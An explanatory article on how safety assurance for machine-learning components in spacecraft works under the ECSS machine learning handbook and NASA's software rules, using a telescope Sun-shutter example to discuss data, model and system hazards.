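# Safety assurance for AI components in spacecraft: hazards in the data, the model and the system

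## How spacecraft software is assured and what a learned component changes

Safety assurance means showing, with evidence that outsiders can check, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. On a spacecraft, much of this work concerns software, which points the antenna, fires the thrusters and switches off failing equipment. Programmers have traditionally specified and written this software line by line, and the space agencies' approval rules assume that they do. Spacecraft and control centres now also use software whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that picks out clouds in satellite images. A learned component consists of this trained software and the processing of its inputs and outputs.

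Most learned components in the space industry still run on the ground. The *Machine learning handbook* (2024) from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) reports more than 300 AI studies finished or under way at the European Space Agency (ESA), and predicts major value from using AI in flight. ECSS is the joint body through which ESA, national agencies and industry associations write common engineering rules. The handbook also acknowledges that existing ECSS software quality requirements suit deterministic control algorithms, and that engineers cannot rely on them to verify a learning system for a critical application. This limitation comes from the way projects approve ordinary flight software.

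### Hazards, failures and severity

Imagine a small space telescope. Direct sunlight would burn its detector, so a shutter has to close whenever the telescope points too close to the Sun. A sensor measures the angle between the Sun and the telescope's line of sight, and the flight software closes the shutter when that angle drops below 30 degrees.

A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to injury, damage or loss of the mission, such as an open shutter on a telescope that points near the Sun. The detector may still survive if the telescope swings past quickly enough. A failure occurs when a part stops doing its job, as when the shutter motor jams. If the motor jams while the telescope faces deep space, the part has failed but the hazard does not yet exist. Operators can also create the hazard while every part is working, by commanding a turn so fast that the telescope sweeps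 across the Sun before the shutter has closed. *Safety*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning in software products, explains that accidents often come from unforeseen interactions between parts that each work as specified. Engineers can also build a safe system from unreliable parts if they add the right safeguards, which matters a great deal for learned components.

Severity is the grade engineers give to the worst effect. ECSS uses four levels: catastrophic, critical, major, and minor or negligible. A burnt detector is critical because it ends the telescope's mission. A shutter that closes unnecessarily loses a few pictures, which is minor. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, defines risk as the combination of severity and frequency. By that definition, a system is safe when its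 risk is below the level society will tolerate, and the committee stresses that engineers cannot set this level alone.

Engineers verify and validate their work throughout development. Verification means checking that the product meets its specification, and validation means checking that it is fit for its purpose. For example, an engineer verifies the code by confirming that it closes the shutter at 30 degrees, and validates the assembled telescope by shining a Sun-strength lamp at it to find out whether 30 degrees protects the detector. ECSS's *Software* (2025), the European standard for engineering space software, defines software validation more narrowly, as confirming that the finished product correctly and completely implements its requirements.

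### From requirements to qualification

A flight project spreads this checking across a series of design reviews, formal milestones at which a board examines the evidence and decides whether work may continue. The reviews involve a customer, such as a space agency, and the supplier who builds the software. ECSS requires at least five reviews for software.

| Review | Finished by then | What the board decides |
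|---|---|---|
| System requirements review | The customer's requirements for the software | Whether all parties accept them as the baseline |
| Preliminary design review | The supplier's own, more detailed specification; the architecture; the plans for verification and validation | Whether the specification answers the customer's requirements and the design can proceed |
| Critical design review | Detailed design, code, and tests against the supplier's specification | Whether the design and its supporting evidence are complete |
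| Qualification review | Tests against the customer's requirements | Whether verification and validation succeeded |
| Acceptance review | Delivery and installation | Whether the customer accepts the product in its operational environment |

The spacecraft goes through its own reviews, several with the same names as the software's, and ECSS links the two schedules. The software's preliminary design review falls between the spacecraft's preliminary and critical design reviews, and its qualification review takes place within the spacecraft's qualification review. The code already exists by the time of the software's critical design review, so teams that want to freeze the detailed design before coding starts can hold an extra review.

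American practice is similar. For each review, NASA's software guidance lists what the team must complete before it begins, which materials the reviewers examine, and which decisions and actions close it. The agency's systems engineering rule, *NPR 7123.1D*, has an appendix of such entrance and success criteria.

The sequence is meant to catch mistakes while they are easy to correct. If someone notices at the preliminary design review that 30 degrees is too tight a limit, the team edits a document, but if the problem is first found in the lamp test shortly before qualification, the team has to change the code and repeat the tests that depended on it.

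### The evidence behind ordinary flight software

Above all, a review board wants to see every customer requirement traced through to the code and tests. The supplier links each requirement to an item in its own specification, then to a component of the architecture, a small unit of the design, lines of code and finally tests. ECSS requires tables that record these links, and the supplier has to justify any code that can't be traced back to a requirement. A reviewer can therefore pick a line of the telescope's software and find out why it exists and which test exercises it.

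Code coverage measures how much of the program the tests have run. Suppose the shutter logic reads `if angle < 30 or sensor_failed: close_shutter()`. A single test at 20 degrees runs every statement, which gives full statement coverage. Decision coverage also needs a case in which the whole condition is false, say 50 degrees with a healthy sensor. The strictest measure, modified condition and decision coverage, requires tests showing that each part of the condition can change the outcome by itself, so the team adds a test at 50 degrees with a failed sensor. ECSS requires 100 per cent on all these measures for the most critical category of software, and 100 per cent on statements and decisions for the category below it. The customer and supplier agree on the remaining figures. Engineers must analyse or inspect any code that tests cannot reach.

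If the requirement is right, the trail gives good reason to believe that the software does what it should and little that it should not, but the trail does not prove that the requirement is right.

### What breaks when the behaviour comes from data

Now suppose the team drops the Sun sensor to save mass and instead trains a neural network to label pictures from a small wide-angle camera as "Sun near" or "no Sun near".

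With a learned component, traceability breaks at the first step, from the requirement to a detailed specification. "Close the shutter when the Sun is near" is still a proper requirement, but nobody can write down what the Sun looks like to a camera at every exposure and angle and through every smear on the lens, so the team supplies examples instead. The National Academies write that the specification for each learning component "is a set of training examples", and it is always incomplete because no team can collect every possible input. Between the examples, safety depends on the assumption that the component responds smoothly, so that a picture between two training pictures should produce an answer between theirs. Some learning methods satisfy that assumption poorly.

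Reading the code does not help much either. The code that runs a neural network consists of loops that multiply and add, and it would look almost the same if the network sorted photographs of dogs. The weights, the thousands or millions of numbers set during training, make this network a Sun detector. ECSS accepts that inspecting the code makes no sense for the more complex models.

The problem with coverage is harder to notice, because the figures still look excellent. The rectified linear unit, a common building block of neural networks, passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero. In code it is one decision inside a loop over all the units. A single picture normally drives some units positive and others negative, so it can bring both statement and decision coverage to 100 per cent. Yet 100 such units can have up to 2^100 (roughly 10^30) combinations of on and off, and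 each combination gives a different formula for computing the answer from the picture. Replacing the trained weights with random numbers would hardly change the coverage report. ECSS counts a neural network's configuration data, including its weights, as software, but its coverage targets apply to statements and decisions in code.

Mathematical proof can fill a small part of the gap. For a given picture x, engineers can sometimes prove local robustness, which means that every picture x′ with d(x, x′) < ε gets the same answer, f(x′) = f(x). Here d measures how far apart two pictures are, and ε is a chosen limit. Choosing d is difficult. A limit on the change in pixel values is easy to handle mathematically, but it does not describe the effect of a smeared lens. *Safety* explains that no model of any interest is robust everywhere, since some inputs always lie close to the boundary between two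 answers. The National Academies add that the proof methods do not scale to large networks, so verification must rely on testing.

Testing a learned component means estimating its error rate. If a network's true error rate is p, the chance that it classifies n new pictures without a mistake is (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 3/n. Classifying 3,000 pictures without a mistake therefore supports, with 95 per cent confidence, an error rate below one in a thousand. Safety engineers in aviation work with limits such as one catastrophic event in 10^9 flight hours. An error on one picture is far from a catastrophe, but the gap between the two figures is so large that much of the safety has to come from outside the network. The calculation also holds only if the test pictures resemble, in kind and in proportion, the ones the camera will take in orbit.

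A National Academies committee concludes that current machine learning components fall short of safety-critical standards, because training favours common cases over rare ones and cannot guarantee steady performance across all operating conditions. The committee would keep the steps of safety engineering, from hazard analysis to monitoring in service, but change how they are carried out. Designers would break the operating conditions into a catalogue of scenarios and set an accuracy target and a data requirement for each. A separate team would collect its own test data. Each component would report its uncertainty in numbers that match how often it is actually wrong. Much of the committee's discussion concerns road vehicles, and the catalogue for a telescope in orbit could be shorter because there are no pedestrians to account for. But the committee also wants engineers to keep collecting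 novel cases in service and retraining on them, which is much easier with a fleet of cars than with a telescope in orbit.

In September 2025, the European satellite manufacturer Thales Alenia Space (2025) said that no universally accepted standard existed for validating safety-critical machine learning in space. By then, ECSS (2025) had put a dedicated machine learning standard on its chart of documents.

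### Data, model and system

Since no single piece of evidence replaces the old trail, safety engineers divide the problem into layers and look for faults in each.

The data layer covers how the team collects, simulates, labels, splits and controls its training and test data. Faults can arise at any of these steps. The telescope's training pictures might never show the Sun half hidden behind the Earth, or someone might have labelled an overexposed Moon as the Sun. A less obvious fault is leakage, where near-copies of training pictures end up in the test set and inflate the score.

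The model layer is the trained network, including its accuracy, robustness, confidence estimates and conversion for flight hardware. A network can learn to rely on a coincidence in its training images. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. A network can also assign high confidence to a wrong answer, or give different answers after engineers shrink it to fit a smaller processor.

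The system layer surrounds the data and the model, and consists of sensors, other software, hardware, operators and procedures. Another program may change the camera's exposure time, so that the network receives pictures unlike any in its training set. The network's answer may be correct but arrive too late to control the shutter. Operators may switch the function off after many false alarms.

Strictly speaking, only the whole system can have a hazard, so faults in the data or the model are causes of hazards. If the training data lacks pictures of a half-hidden Sun, the network can give a wrong answer that leaves the shutter open. This damages the detector only if the telescope is pointing at the Sun and no other safeguard works. The cheapest remedy may well be in a different layer from the fault. Engineers can add pictures to the data, retrain the model with more weight on rare cases, or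 fit a simple light sensor that closes the shutter whatever the network's output.

The operational design domain is the stated range of conditions in which a learned component is meant to work. For the telescope, these might be certain exposure times, camera temperatures and positions of the Earth. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety cage is conventional software or hardware, such as the simple light sensor, that checks a learned component and blocks or replaces its unsafe outputs.

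### Why space is a hard place for this

Carmakers can record millions of kilometres of road before they sell a car, but a spacecraft team often has no real data, because the mission has not flown yet or the owners of earlier data will not share them. ECSS expects that, in practice, projects will rely on simulators, artificial images and laboratory recordings made with the real equipment. These recordings are slow to produce and can miss the changes in temperature and light that occur in orbit.

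Engineers have few ways to fix problems after launch. They can send up new software, and ECSS requires the maintainer to plan for doing so until the end of the spacecraft's life. Replacing a network's weights in flight is therefore possible in principle, but nobody can wipe the lens. If the spacecraft is far away, an operator on the ground also cannot catch a bad answer in time, because a radio signal takes a little over a second to reach the Moon and between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars. A shutter that must close within two seconds therefore has to work without help from the ground.

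Computing power is also scarce. ECSS's reference values for spare processor capacity fall from 50 per cent at the preliminary design review to 25 per cent at acceptance, which leaves three quarters of an often modest processor for everything on board. Checking the robustness of a single answer can take as much computation as running the network several thousand times, according to *Safety*. Few flight computers could do that for every picture, so engineers have to run these checks before launch, on pictures they have chosen.

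## The European handbook for machine learning in space systems

ECSS published its *Machine learning handbook* (ECSS-E-HB-40-02A) in November 2024. Airbus led the working group that wrote it, and the other members came from ESA, the French and German space agencies, the rocket builder ArianeGroup and the software companies MathWorks and Spacebel. In a presentation of the draft, ECSS called the approach "bottom-up", meaning that the guidance starts with the data, then covers the model and its tests, and ends with the whole system.

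The handbook is advisory. ECSS standards apply to a supplier through its contract, and *Description, implementation and general requirements* (ECSS, 2025) covers how this works. The customer first tailors the standards by dropping or changing requirements that do not suit the project, and the supplier then passes them on to its own suppliers. Most recommendations in the handbook begin with "it is advised" or "it is recommended", so a supplier who skips a robustness test breaks no rule unless the customer has written that test into the contract. ECSS acknowledges that each project still defines its own standards for AI, and it has no plans for a certification scheme like the one for aircraft.

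ECSS (2023) sent the draft out for public review as a "Machine learning qualification handbook", and the review drew 180 comments. The published title omits the word "qualification". The final text also reuses a sentence about the "qualification" of learned software from an early project description, DIN's *Machine Learning Qualification for Space Applications Handbook*, but replaces that word with "verification and validation". The change suits the contents, because the handbook helps a supplier gather evidence but sets almost no pass marks. The customer's review board has to decide how much evidence is enough.

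### Quality properties that no longer fit

Two existing standards cover ordinary space software. ECSS-E-ST-40 sets out the engineering process, including reviews, traceability and coverage, and ECSS-Q-ST-80 deals with software product assurance, the independent check on quality. The edition of ECSS-Q-ST-80 that the working group examined asks suppliers to specify quality under ten headings: functionality, reliability, maintainability, reusability, suitability for safety, security, usability, efficiency, portability and development effectiveness. ECSS considers many of these very hard to apply to learned software. The table lists the hardest to apply and two subjects that had no heading in the standard.

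| Property | Problem with learned software | What the handbook adds |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Examples replace a complete specification, so success is a matter of degree | Performance targets on unseen data and on selected groups of cases |
| Reliability | A trained network repeats its answer to an old picture, but its answer to a new one is uncertain | Statistical tests, and tests on data unlike the training data |
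| Maintainability | Training twice on the same data can produce two different networks | Records of data, splits and software versions, with new tests after a change |
| Reusability | A network adapted from another task can keep unwanted behaviour | Tests for unintended behaviour, or no reuse |
| Portability | Shrinking a network for a flight processor can change its answers | Repeated tests, including on the flight hardware |
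| No heading: data | Behaviour depends on data that the list ignores | Data properties, and a comparison with the operational design domain |
| No heading: robustness and explainability | Inspecting the code says little about either | Robustness tests, and methods for explaining single answers |

Many of the additions come from DEEL, a research project in which certification experts from aviation, rail and the car industry worked with AI specialists. An ESA technical note from 2021 concluded that minor updates could make the ECSS list suitable for machine learning. Minor updates are enough for the headings, but a review board can make little use of a heading such as "robustness" without a measure and a limit, and the handbook leaves each space project to define both.

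The working group recommends following ECSS-E-ST-40 as far as possible and tailoring out only the activities whose inputs do not exist. The standard still applies in full to the ordinary code around a network. For the network itself, the group suggests replacing code coverage with neuron coverage, which ECSS calls a proxy for how effective the test data are. One version counts a hidden unit as covered once some test input has given it a positive value. This is better than measuring coverage of the loop that runs the network, but it is still a weak measure. If one picture activates half the units and a second activates the other half, the two pictures give full coverage but leave almost every combination of units untested.

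### Checking the data

The guidance on data begins before anyone has chosen a model, since the type and amount of data can rule some models out. Engineers first explore the data for patterns, outliers and gaps. They then assess seven properties taken from DEEL:

- accuracy: how faithfully a value represents reality
- accessibility: how much effort it takes to obtain the data
- consistency: how far processing has changed values and formats
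- relevance and fitness: whether the data suit the task and suffice for it
- timeliness: whether the data are out of date
- traceability: whether the source and every processing step are known
- usability: whether the data are credible and within acceptable ranges

ECSS admits that these are too general to assess directly and adds more practical checks. Engineers should look for missing or duplicated values, bias and noise. They should also confirm where the data came from and protect the files from corruption in storage. Where people label the data, ECSS wants written labelling rules and experts in the field closely involved.

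A dataset's weak points depend on its source. Real recordings represent the task well but often have gaps and need labels. Simulated images are complete and labelled but may not look like what the camera will see. Spacecraft projects mostly depend on simulated data, so representativeness deserves the most attention.

Engineers judge it by comparing the data with the operational design domain, an idea ECSS takes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU. The domain gives a range or a list of allowed values for each operating parameter, and the data should cover all of it, including worst cases and corner cases. The telescope in the previous section, for example, uses a network to label camera pictures "Sun near" or "no Sun near" so that a shutter can close in time. Dividing its ranges of exposure time, camera temperature and Earth position into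 ten steps each gives 1,000 combinations, and six parameters would give a million. A data set can include every exposure time and every temperature and still contain no long exposures from a cold camera. ECSS does not specify how finely to divide the ranges or how many pictures each combination needs. Researchers were still working on this in 2026, when *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* addressed how to make such coverage verifiable.

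ECSS suggests ending the first assessment of the data with a Data Readiness Review, an idea from the ESA technical note. A board would examine whether the team can access the data, whether the data represent reality faithfully, and in what context they were collected. The review is optional, unlike the five software reviews that ECSS requires. Since model selection comes after it, it makes sense to hold it well before the critical design review, by which time the code exists. ECSS also advises repeating the assessment each time the data set changes, which usually happens several times during development.

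### Keeping the test set apart

Once the data are ready, the team splits them into three sets. It fits the weights on the training set, uses the validation set to choose settings such as the learning rate, and keeps the test set for a single evaluation of the best candidate model. Artificially altered copies of images may go into the training and validation sets but not the test set. ECSS mentions splits such as 80, 10 and 10 per cent for fewer than 10,000 samples, and considers 98, 1 and 1 per cent appropriate for more than a million.

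These percentages are common practice in machine learning, but they are unrelated to how safe the component must be. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, a test set of 1,000 pictures without a mistake supports an error rate below 0.3 per cent. One per cent of a million pictures is 10,000, which supports a rate below 0.03 per cent if there are again no mistakes. A project that needs to show fewer than one error in 100,000 pictures needs about 300,000 test pictures without a mistake, whatever share of the total that is. It makes more sense to work out the size of the test set from the required error rate and use the remaining pictures for training.

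The rule that a team use its test set only once also conflicts with later advice in the handbook. After training, engineers often compress the network for the flight processor. ECSS recommends evaluating the compressed network on the test set again and, if the result is poor, trying another compression method, another architecture or more training data. Each round lets the team pick whichever version happens to do well on those pictures, so the final score gradually becomes too optimistic. A second test set, held back for the version that will fly, would avoid this. The National Academies committee's proposal that a separate team collect its own test data would serve the same purpose.

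An error rate measured in testing can become inaccurate in orbit if the mix of inputs changes. Suppose the telescope's network errs on 0.1 per cent of ordinary pictures and on 5 per cent of pictures with the Earth in view, and the Earth appears in a tenth of all pictures. The overall error rate is 0.59 per cent. If a new observing plan puts the Earth in half the pictures, the rate rises to 2.55 per cent, although no new kind of picture has appeared. ECSS therefore recommends monitoring how often each kind of input occurs in service, as well as whether inputs stay within range.

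### Choosing and testing the model

ECSS advises teams to start with the simplest model that might work, and to consider a solution without machine learning. It recommends models that people can interpret unless a more complex one performs clearly better. To judge a network's performance, teams can give the same task to human experts or existing software and measure how far the network falls short of them.

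The handbook contains one numerical rule of thumb, which shows why general pass marks are risky. It concerns the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), which combines precision P (the share of alarms that are right) with recall R (the share of real events that the network finds). ECSS suggests aiming for more than 0.9 and discarding algorithms below 0.8, but warns that the acceptable level depends heavily on the application. Suppose 100 test pictures show the Sun near. One network finds 85 of them with no false alarms and scores 0.92. Another finds all 100 but raises 30 false alarms and scores 0.87. The first scores higher but would leave the shutter open in 15 of the 100 dangerous cases, while the second would only lose some pictures. ECSS recommends concentrating on recall when missed events matter most, and for the telescope that advice should override the rule of thumb.

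Engineers derive the model's requirements, including safety requirements, from the operational design domain. They then test the model on the groups of cases that matter most, as well as measuring its average performance. For the telescope, they could collect all the pictures with a half-hidden Sun and require higher recall on that group than on the whole set.

The handbook covers global as well as local robustness. Global robustness is the ability to perform the intended function when inputs are abnormal or unknown. Engineers can improve local robustness by adding noise to the training images, preferably noise generated by a model of the real camera that accounts for ageing. They examine global robustness by feeding the network data from outside its training range and observing both its outputs and the response of any backup system. ECSS also lists tests with deliberately manipulated inputs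 and with bits flipped in the weights to imitate radiation damage.

A formal proof can cover a whole set of inputs. Engineers calculate a region that is certain to contain the network's output for every allowed input. If the whole region lies inside the set of safe outputs, no allowed input can produce an unsafe output. The region is usually larger than the real set of outputs, so if it extends beyond the safe set, the network may be unsafe or the calculation may be too coarse. This approach suits a controller with a few numerical inputs and a maximum thruster command. It is much harder to use on the telescope, because nobody can define the set of all pictures with the Sun near. ECSS warns that proofs become difficult even for shallow networks and can take more computing power than training did.

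For rare failures, the handbook points to subset simulation. Engineers define a chain of increasingly bad conditions that ends in the failure, estimate the chance of reaching each condition from the one before, and multiply these chances together. For example, six steps with a one-in-ten chance each give a failure probability of 10^-6. Each step takes far fewer simulated cases than searching for the failure directly with random tests. The result still depends on an assumed probability for every input, so a poor model of conditions in orbit makes the risk estimate unreliable.

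### Criticality categories and the safeguard left outside

At system level, ECSS assigns a learned component to one of the same four criticality categories as any other software. The category depends on the worst effect of a failure and on whether there is a safeguard (a "compensating provision" in ECSS terms). The safeguard can be hardware, software or an operating procedure, as long as it meets requirements in the dependability and safety standards.

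| Worst effect of a failure | Category without a safeguard | Category with a safeguard | Category of the safeguard if it is software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as loss of life | A | B | A |
| Critical, such as loss of the mission | B | C | B |
| Major, such as a badly degraded mission | C | D | C |
| Minor or negligible | D | – | – |

A safeguard lowers the component's category by one step. If the safeguard is itself software, it takes the category the component would otherwise have had, so the demanding work has to be done on the safeguard instead.

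A cargo spacecraft might use a learned component to judge its distance from a crewed space station. A collision could kill the crew, so a failure of this function is classed as catastrophic. Without a safeguard, the component belongs in category A, which the handbook excludes from its scope. If the designers add conventional software that checks the distance and can abort the approach, the learned component drops to category B and comes within scope. The checking software is then in category A, outside the handbook's scope. The handbook's docking example, where a conventional filter guards against a collision described as catastrophic, leads to the same classification.

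This division makes sense because the existing standards were written for conventional safeguards and require their strictest code coverage for category A. ECSS also advises against using one learned component to protect against another. But the safeguard needs limits, such as how far the estimated distance may stray before the ship aborts, and engineers may set these from tests of the learned component. A distribution check depends on data even more directly, because it compares each new input with the training data and raises an alarm if the input looks unfamiliar. Full code coverage would show that the comparison runs correctly, but not whether its threshold is right. For the most dangerous functions, neither the handbook nor the older standards deal properly with this data-derived part of the safeguard. A hardware switch or an operator's procedure would avoid category A software altogether,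 provided it acts quickly enough.

The table also allows a learned component that can end an uncrewed mission to fly in category B with no safeguard, because the loss of an uncrewed mission is classed as critical. The telescope's Sun detector would be in category B without its simple light sensor and in category C with it. ECSS recommends considering further protection against every critical or catastrophic failure, but the categories alone do not require it.

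### The network as a black box

For acceptance, ECSS recommends that engineers treat the learned component as a black box and study how it affects everything around it. ECSS again uses EASA's terms, in which an AI-based system contains subsystems and at least one of these contains a learned component, called an AI constituent. Engineers can generally qualify the hardware and software outside the AI constituent in the usual way.

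The mission requirements determine what performance is acceptable. The team then carries out, at a minimum, a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which tabulates each way an item can fail and the local and system effects of that failure. The handbook lists generic failure modes, such as a wrong value or a late answer. If an effect is serious, the designers build a safety cage around the component.

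There are good reasons to treat the model as a black box. Looking inside a large network seldom explains its behaviour, and engineers can complete the FMEA before anyone has chosen or trained a model. At that stage they can see that the shutter will stay open if the model fails to detect the Sun, and they can add a light sensor while the design still has room for one. The analysis also remains valid after retraining, as long as the inputs, outputs and task stay the same. Systems engineers have long handled complicated equipment from outside suppliers in much the same way.

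Treating the model as a black box works less well for estimating how likely failures are. An FMEA can establish how bad a wrong answer would be, but how often it will happen depends on the data and the model. The extended form of the analysis, which ranks failures by severity and probability together, needs that probability. Errors that occur together are also easy to overlook. If the telescope carries two cameras with identical networks, listing them in separate rows of the table might suggest that one can cover for the other. However, both networks learned from the same pictures and may both miss a half-hidden Sun. Separate processors and power supplies, which ECSS suggests for the model and its safety cage in category B, would not help with that. Black-box analysis is good for finding where protection is needed, but engineers have to examine the data and the model to judge how often it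 will be needed and whether two parts share a weakness.

### Does training raise safety questions?

The section on FMEA contains a more doubtful assumption, that during training "no safety relevant aspects must be considered". ECSS's only stated reason is that the analysis treats the model as the lowest unit of software. On a narrow reading, the assumption is harmless because training takes place on a computer on the ground, where bad weights can't damage a spacecraft, and the FMEA covers only the finished component. One could add that safety depends on the function and its safeguards, so the people who train the model can concentrate on performance.

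Other parts of the handbook contradict a broader reading of the assumption, under which the training team would not need to know which mistakes are dangerous. ECSS includes safety requirements in the requirements for the model, asks for worst cases in the data, and suggests retraining on new examples when the model performs badly on a high-risk group. It also recommends using the safety cage's rules to guide training. The team then minimises L + λP, where L measures ordinary errors, P is a penalty that grows as outputs approach the cage's limits, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

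Safety requirements should also shape the training data. If the hazard analysis shows that a half-hidden Sun is the most dangerous case, the team needs many carefully labelled pictures of it, with enough set aside for a separate test. A training set that copies the mix of pictures expected in orbit might contain almost none, and a penalty in the loss function can't make up for missing examples. A safety cage can catch some of the resulting errors, but if it intervenes too often, the learned function may become useless.

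A team that follows the handbook from front to back collects the data, trains and tests the model, and only then does the FMEA. Adding pictures at that stage may require another round of slow laboratory recordings. Since the FMEA does not require a finished model, a project can do a first version before the Data Readiness Review and use it to decide which cases the data must include. The review board could then check the data against those cases.

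### After launch

Work on the model continues after acceptance, because sensors wear out and equipment breaks. ECSS recommends planning early which figures the spacecraft will record, since on-board storage and transmission to the ground are limited. Useful figures include the spread of the inputs, the number of invalid outputs and how close the outputs come to the limits of the safety cage. Engineers should retrain the model on the ground, and the spacecraft should be able to receive new weights securely.

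A new model should not take over at once. In a shadow deployment, it runs alongside the old model, and engineers compare their outputs while the spacecraft uses only the old model's. Another method gives the new model a small share of the cases and gradually increases it. That may suit image processing, where one bad result does little harm, but for a shutter or a thruster, even a small share could include a case where an error is fatal.

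### Aviation guidance and the coming standard

The handbook borrows heavily from aviation, where the guidance was still unfinished. EUROCAE and SAE, which publish industry standards for aircraft, formed a joint working group on AI in 2019 that grew to more than 500 members. The group first reviewed where existing assurance methods fail for machine learning. Its next document, numbered ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE, is a process standard for developing and certifying learned components in aircraft. ECSS expects that the space industry can reuse much of this standard. The handbook, published in November 2024, still listed the standard's planned publication date as 2023.

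EASA's guidance is limited in a different way, by the levels of autonomy it covers. It sorts AI into assistance to a human (Level 1), collaboration between human and machine (Level 2), and greater autonomy of the machine (Level 3). The handbook cites the first issue of EASA's concept paper, which covers only Level 1, and the second issue extends to Level 2. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI for engineering and operating missions, also cites a proposed third issue, on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and rule-based AI. A network that closes a telescope's shutter with no operator involved is closest to Level 3. ECSS says that space projects generally aim for as much autonomy as the risk allows, so the first two issues offer the least help with the cases these projects care about most.

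ECSS is preparing a standard, ECSS-E-ST-40-02C, on machine learning software engineering, verification and validation. The standard appeared on an ECSS chart dated October 2024, a month before the handbook came out, and a year later ECSS (2025) still marked it as a new document "in production or planned". It was missing from ECSS's *Active Standards* list, which carries a notice from June 2026. ECSS revised ECSS-E-ST-40 and ECSS-Q-ST-80 in April 2025, so users of the handbook have to check its references against the newer editions.

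An ESA project with Airbus Defence and Space and the Polish company KP Labs could supply some of the missing detail. The partners are working on a verification plan and a software framework for machine learning in space, and are applying them to finding anomalies in satellite telemetry, navigating by camera, and observing the Earth. These uses are a good test because a missed anomaly, a wrong distance and a mislabelled field differ greatly in severity and in how quickly someone can correct them. The partners hope to extend the handbook and help establish an industry-wide standard.

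Newer guidance has also come from outside ECSS. In October 2026, ENFIELD, an EU-funded research network, released *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development* (AAM refers to new forms of air transport). In it, Vidal Franco and Neophytides (2026) argue that technical performance alone will not bring learned components into operation. They also call for measured uncertainty, results that agree with physics, tests on shifted data, human oversight and a deterministic fallback. Much of this overlaps with the handbook, but the guidelines put more emphasis on measured uncertainty. BSI's *Guidelines for the management of use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a proposed ISO document on managing AI in space projects, with plans for risk, data quality and human oversight. The ISO document would not cover the technical details of AI.

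## NASA's software rules applied to AI

NASA starts from the rules that cover all its software and adds advice on AI, whereas ECSS wrote a separate handbook for machine learning. NASA (2022) sets the engineering requirements in NPR 7150.2. NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022; NASA-STD-8739.8) covers the checks on quality and safety, and NPR 7150.2 requires project managers to apply it. NASA's online software handbook, NASA-HDBK-2203, gives practical guidance on meeting both documents' requirements, and two of its topics deal with AI.

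As of December 2026, the revisions in force are NPR 7150.2D, which took effect on 8 March 2022 and expires on 8 March 2027, and NASA-STD-8739.8B, approved on 8 September 2022. In both, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommended practice. Most of NASA's advice on AI uses "should". Contractors, including the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, have to meet the requirements only as far as their contracts specify. NASA's centres and projects can also add their own requirements (Tashakkor, 2024, *Verification and Validation of the OS for NASA*).

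### How software becomes safety-critical

NASA sorts software into classes by purpose, from Class A for crewed spacecraft and Class B for uncrewed ones down to Class F for office computing. Separately, the project manager and the safety organisation decide whether each component is safety-critical. They work from the hazard analysis, and under the standard a component qualifies if it does any one of these things:

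- causes a hazard or contributes to one
- controls or mitigates a hazard
- controls a safety-critical function
- limits the damage after a hazardous event
- detects a potentially hazardous state, reports it and takes corrective action

The telescope's network meets two of NASA's criteria for safety-critical software because it controls the hazard by closing the shutter, and a wrong answer contributes to the hazard by leaving the shutter open. Under ECSS rules, adding a simple light sensor as a safeguard would lower the network's category by one step. NASA classifies software only as safety-critical or not, so the network stays safety-critical as long as its answer can leave the detector exposed.

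Among other things, NPR 7150.2D requires the software to check the integrity of its inputs and outputs, and it forbids a design in which a single software event or action can start an identified hazard. A design in which one wrong label could open the shutter towards the Sun would break the second rule. The team could require two successive pictures to agree, which would stop a random glitch from opening the shutter. But the network could still mislabel a half-hidden Sun in both pictures, so the light sensor is the better remedy.

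Other requirements have little effect on a network. NPR 7150.2D limits the cyclomatic complexity of safety-critical code to 15. For a simple function, cyclomatic complexity is the number of decisions plus one. The code for a basic network might contain three nested loops and one decision in the rectified linear unit, which gives a complexity of 5 regardless of how many weights the network has.

### What NASA expects from a project that uses AI

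Topic 7.25 of the handbook covers software engineering for AI. It rests on the principle that AI is implemented in software, so software development processes govern it. Topic 8.25, NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, covers assurance and confirms that AI must still satisfy every requirement in NPR 7150.2. Safety Critical Labs' *AI Requirements Framework* (2026), a proposal by a NASA-affiliated developer that is not agency policy, lists nine areas that existing standards fail to address, including test coverage and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. The two positions are compatible because a requirement to test software applies to a neural network but does not define what counts as enough testing.

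NASA advises projects to use AI only when nobody can code the rules explicitly or when the problem is inherently statistical. The telescope's designers would struggle to meet either condition, because a conventional Sun sensor and a fixed limit of 30 degrees already did the job. They replaced the sensor to save mass, and a reviewer could reasonably ask whether the saving justifies the extra risk. A stronger candidate is perception in poor visibility, which *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) mentions as a problem that conventional engineering cannot readily solve.

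If the project goes ahead, its data become part of the software product, so the team has to archive, version, validate and document the training and test sets, the weights and the modelling assumptions. NASA connects this duty with an existing requirement that suppliers give the agency access to the models and data used to generate code automatically. The comparison works well because training also generates the part of the software that determines its behaviour. Without the data and settings, an investigator could rerun the network but could not find out why it learned to ignore a half-hidden Sun.

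NASA also accepts probabilistic acceptance thresholds, which each project sets for itself. A frozen network can be fully deterministic, as The Air Current notes in an article on aviation's efforts, so the probability comes from not knowing which pictures it will be given. Suppose the telescope team wants 95 per cent confidence that the network misses fewer than one in a thousand dangerous pictures. By the 3/n rule, the team needs to test about 3,000 pictures with the Sun near and get no misses. Allowing one miss raises the number of pictures to about 4,700, and allowing two raises it to about 6,300. The team has to choose the number of pictures and the permitted misses before the test, because otherwise it could keep adding pictures until the result happened to pass.

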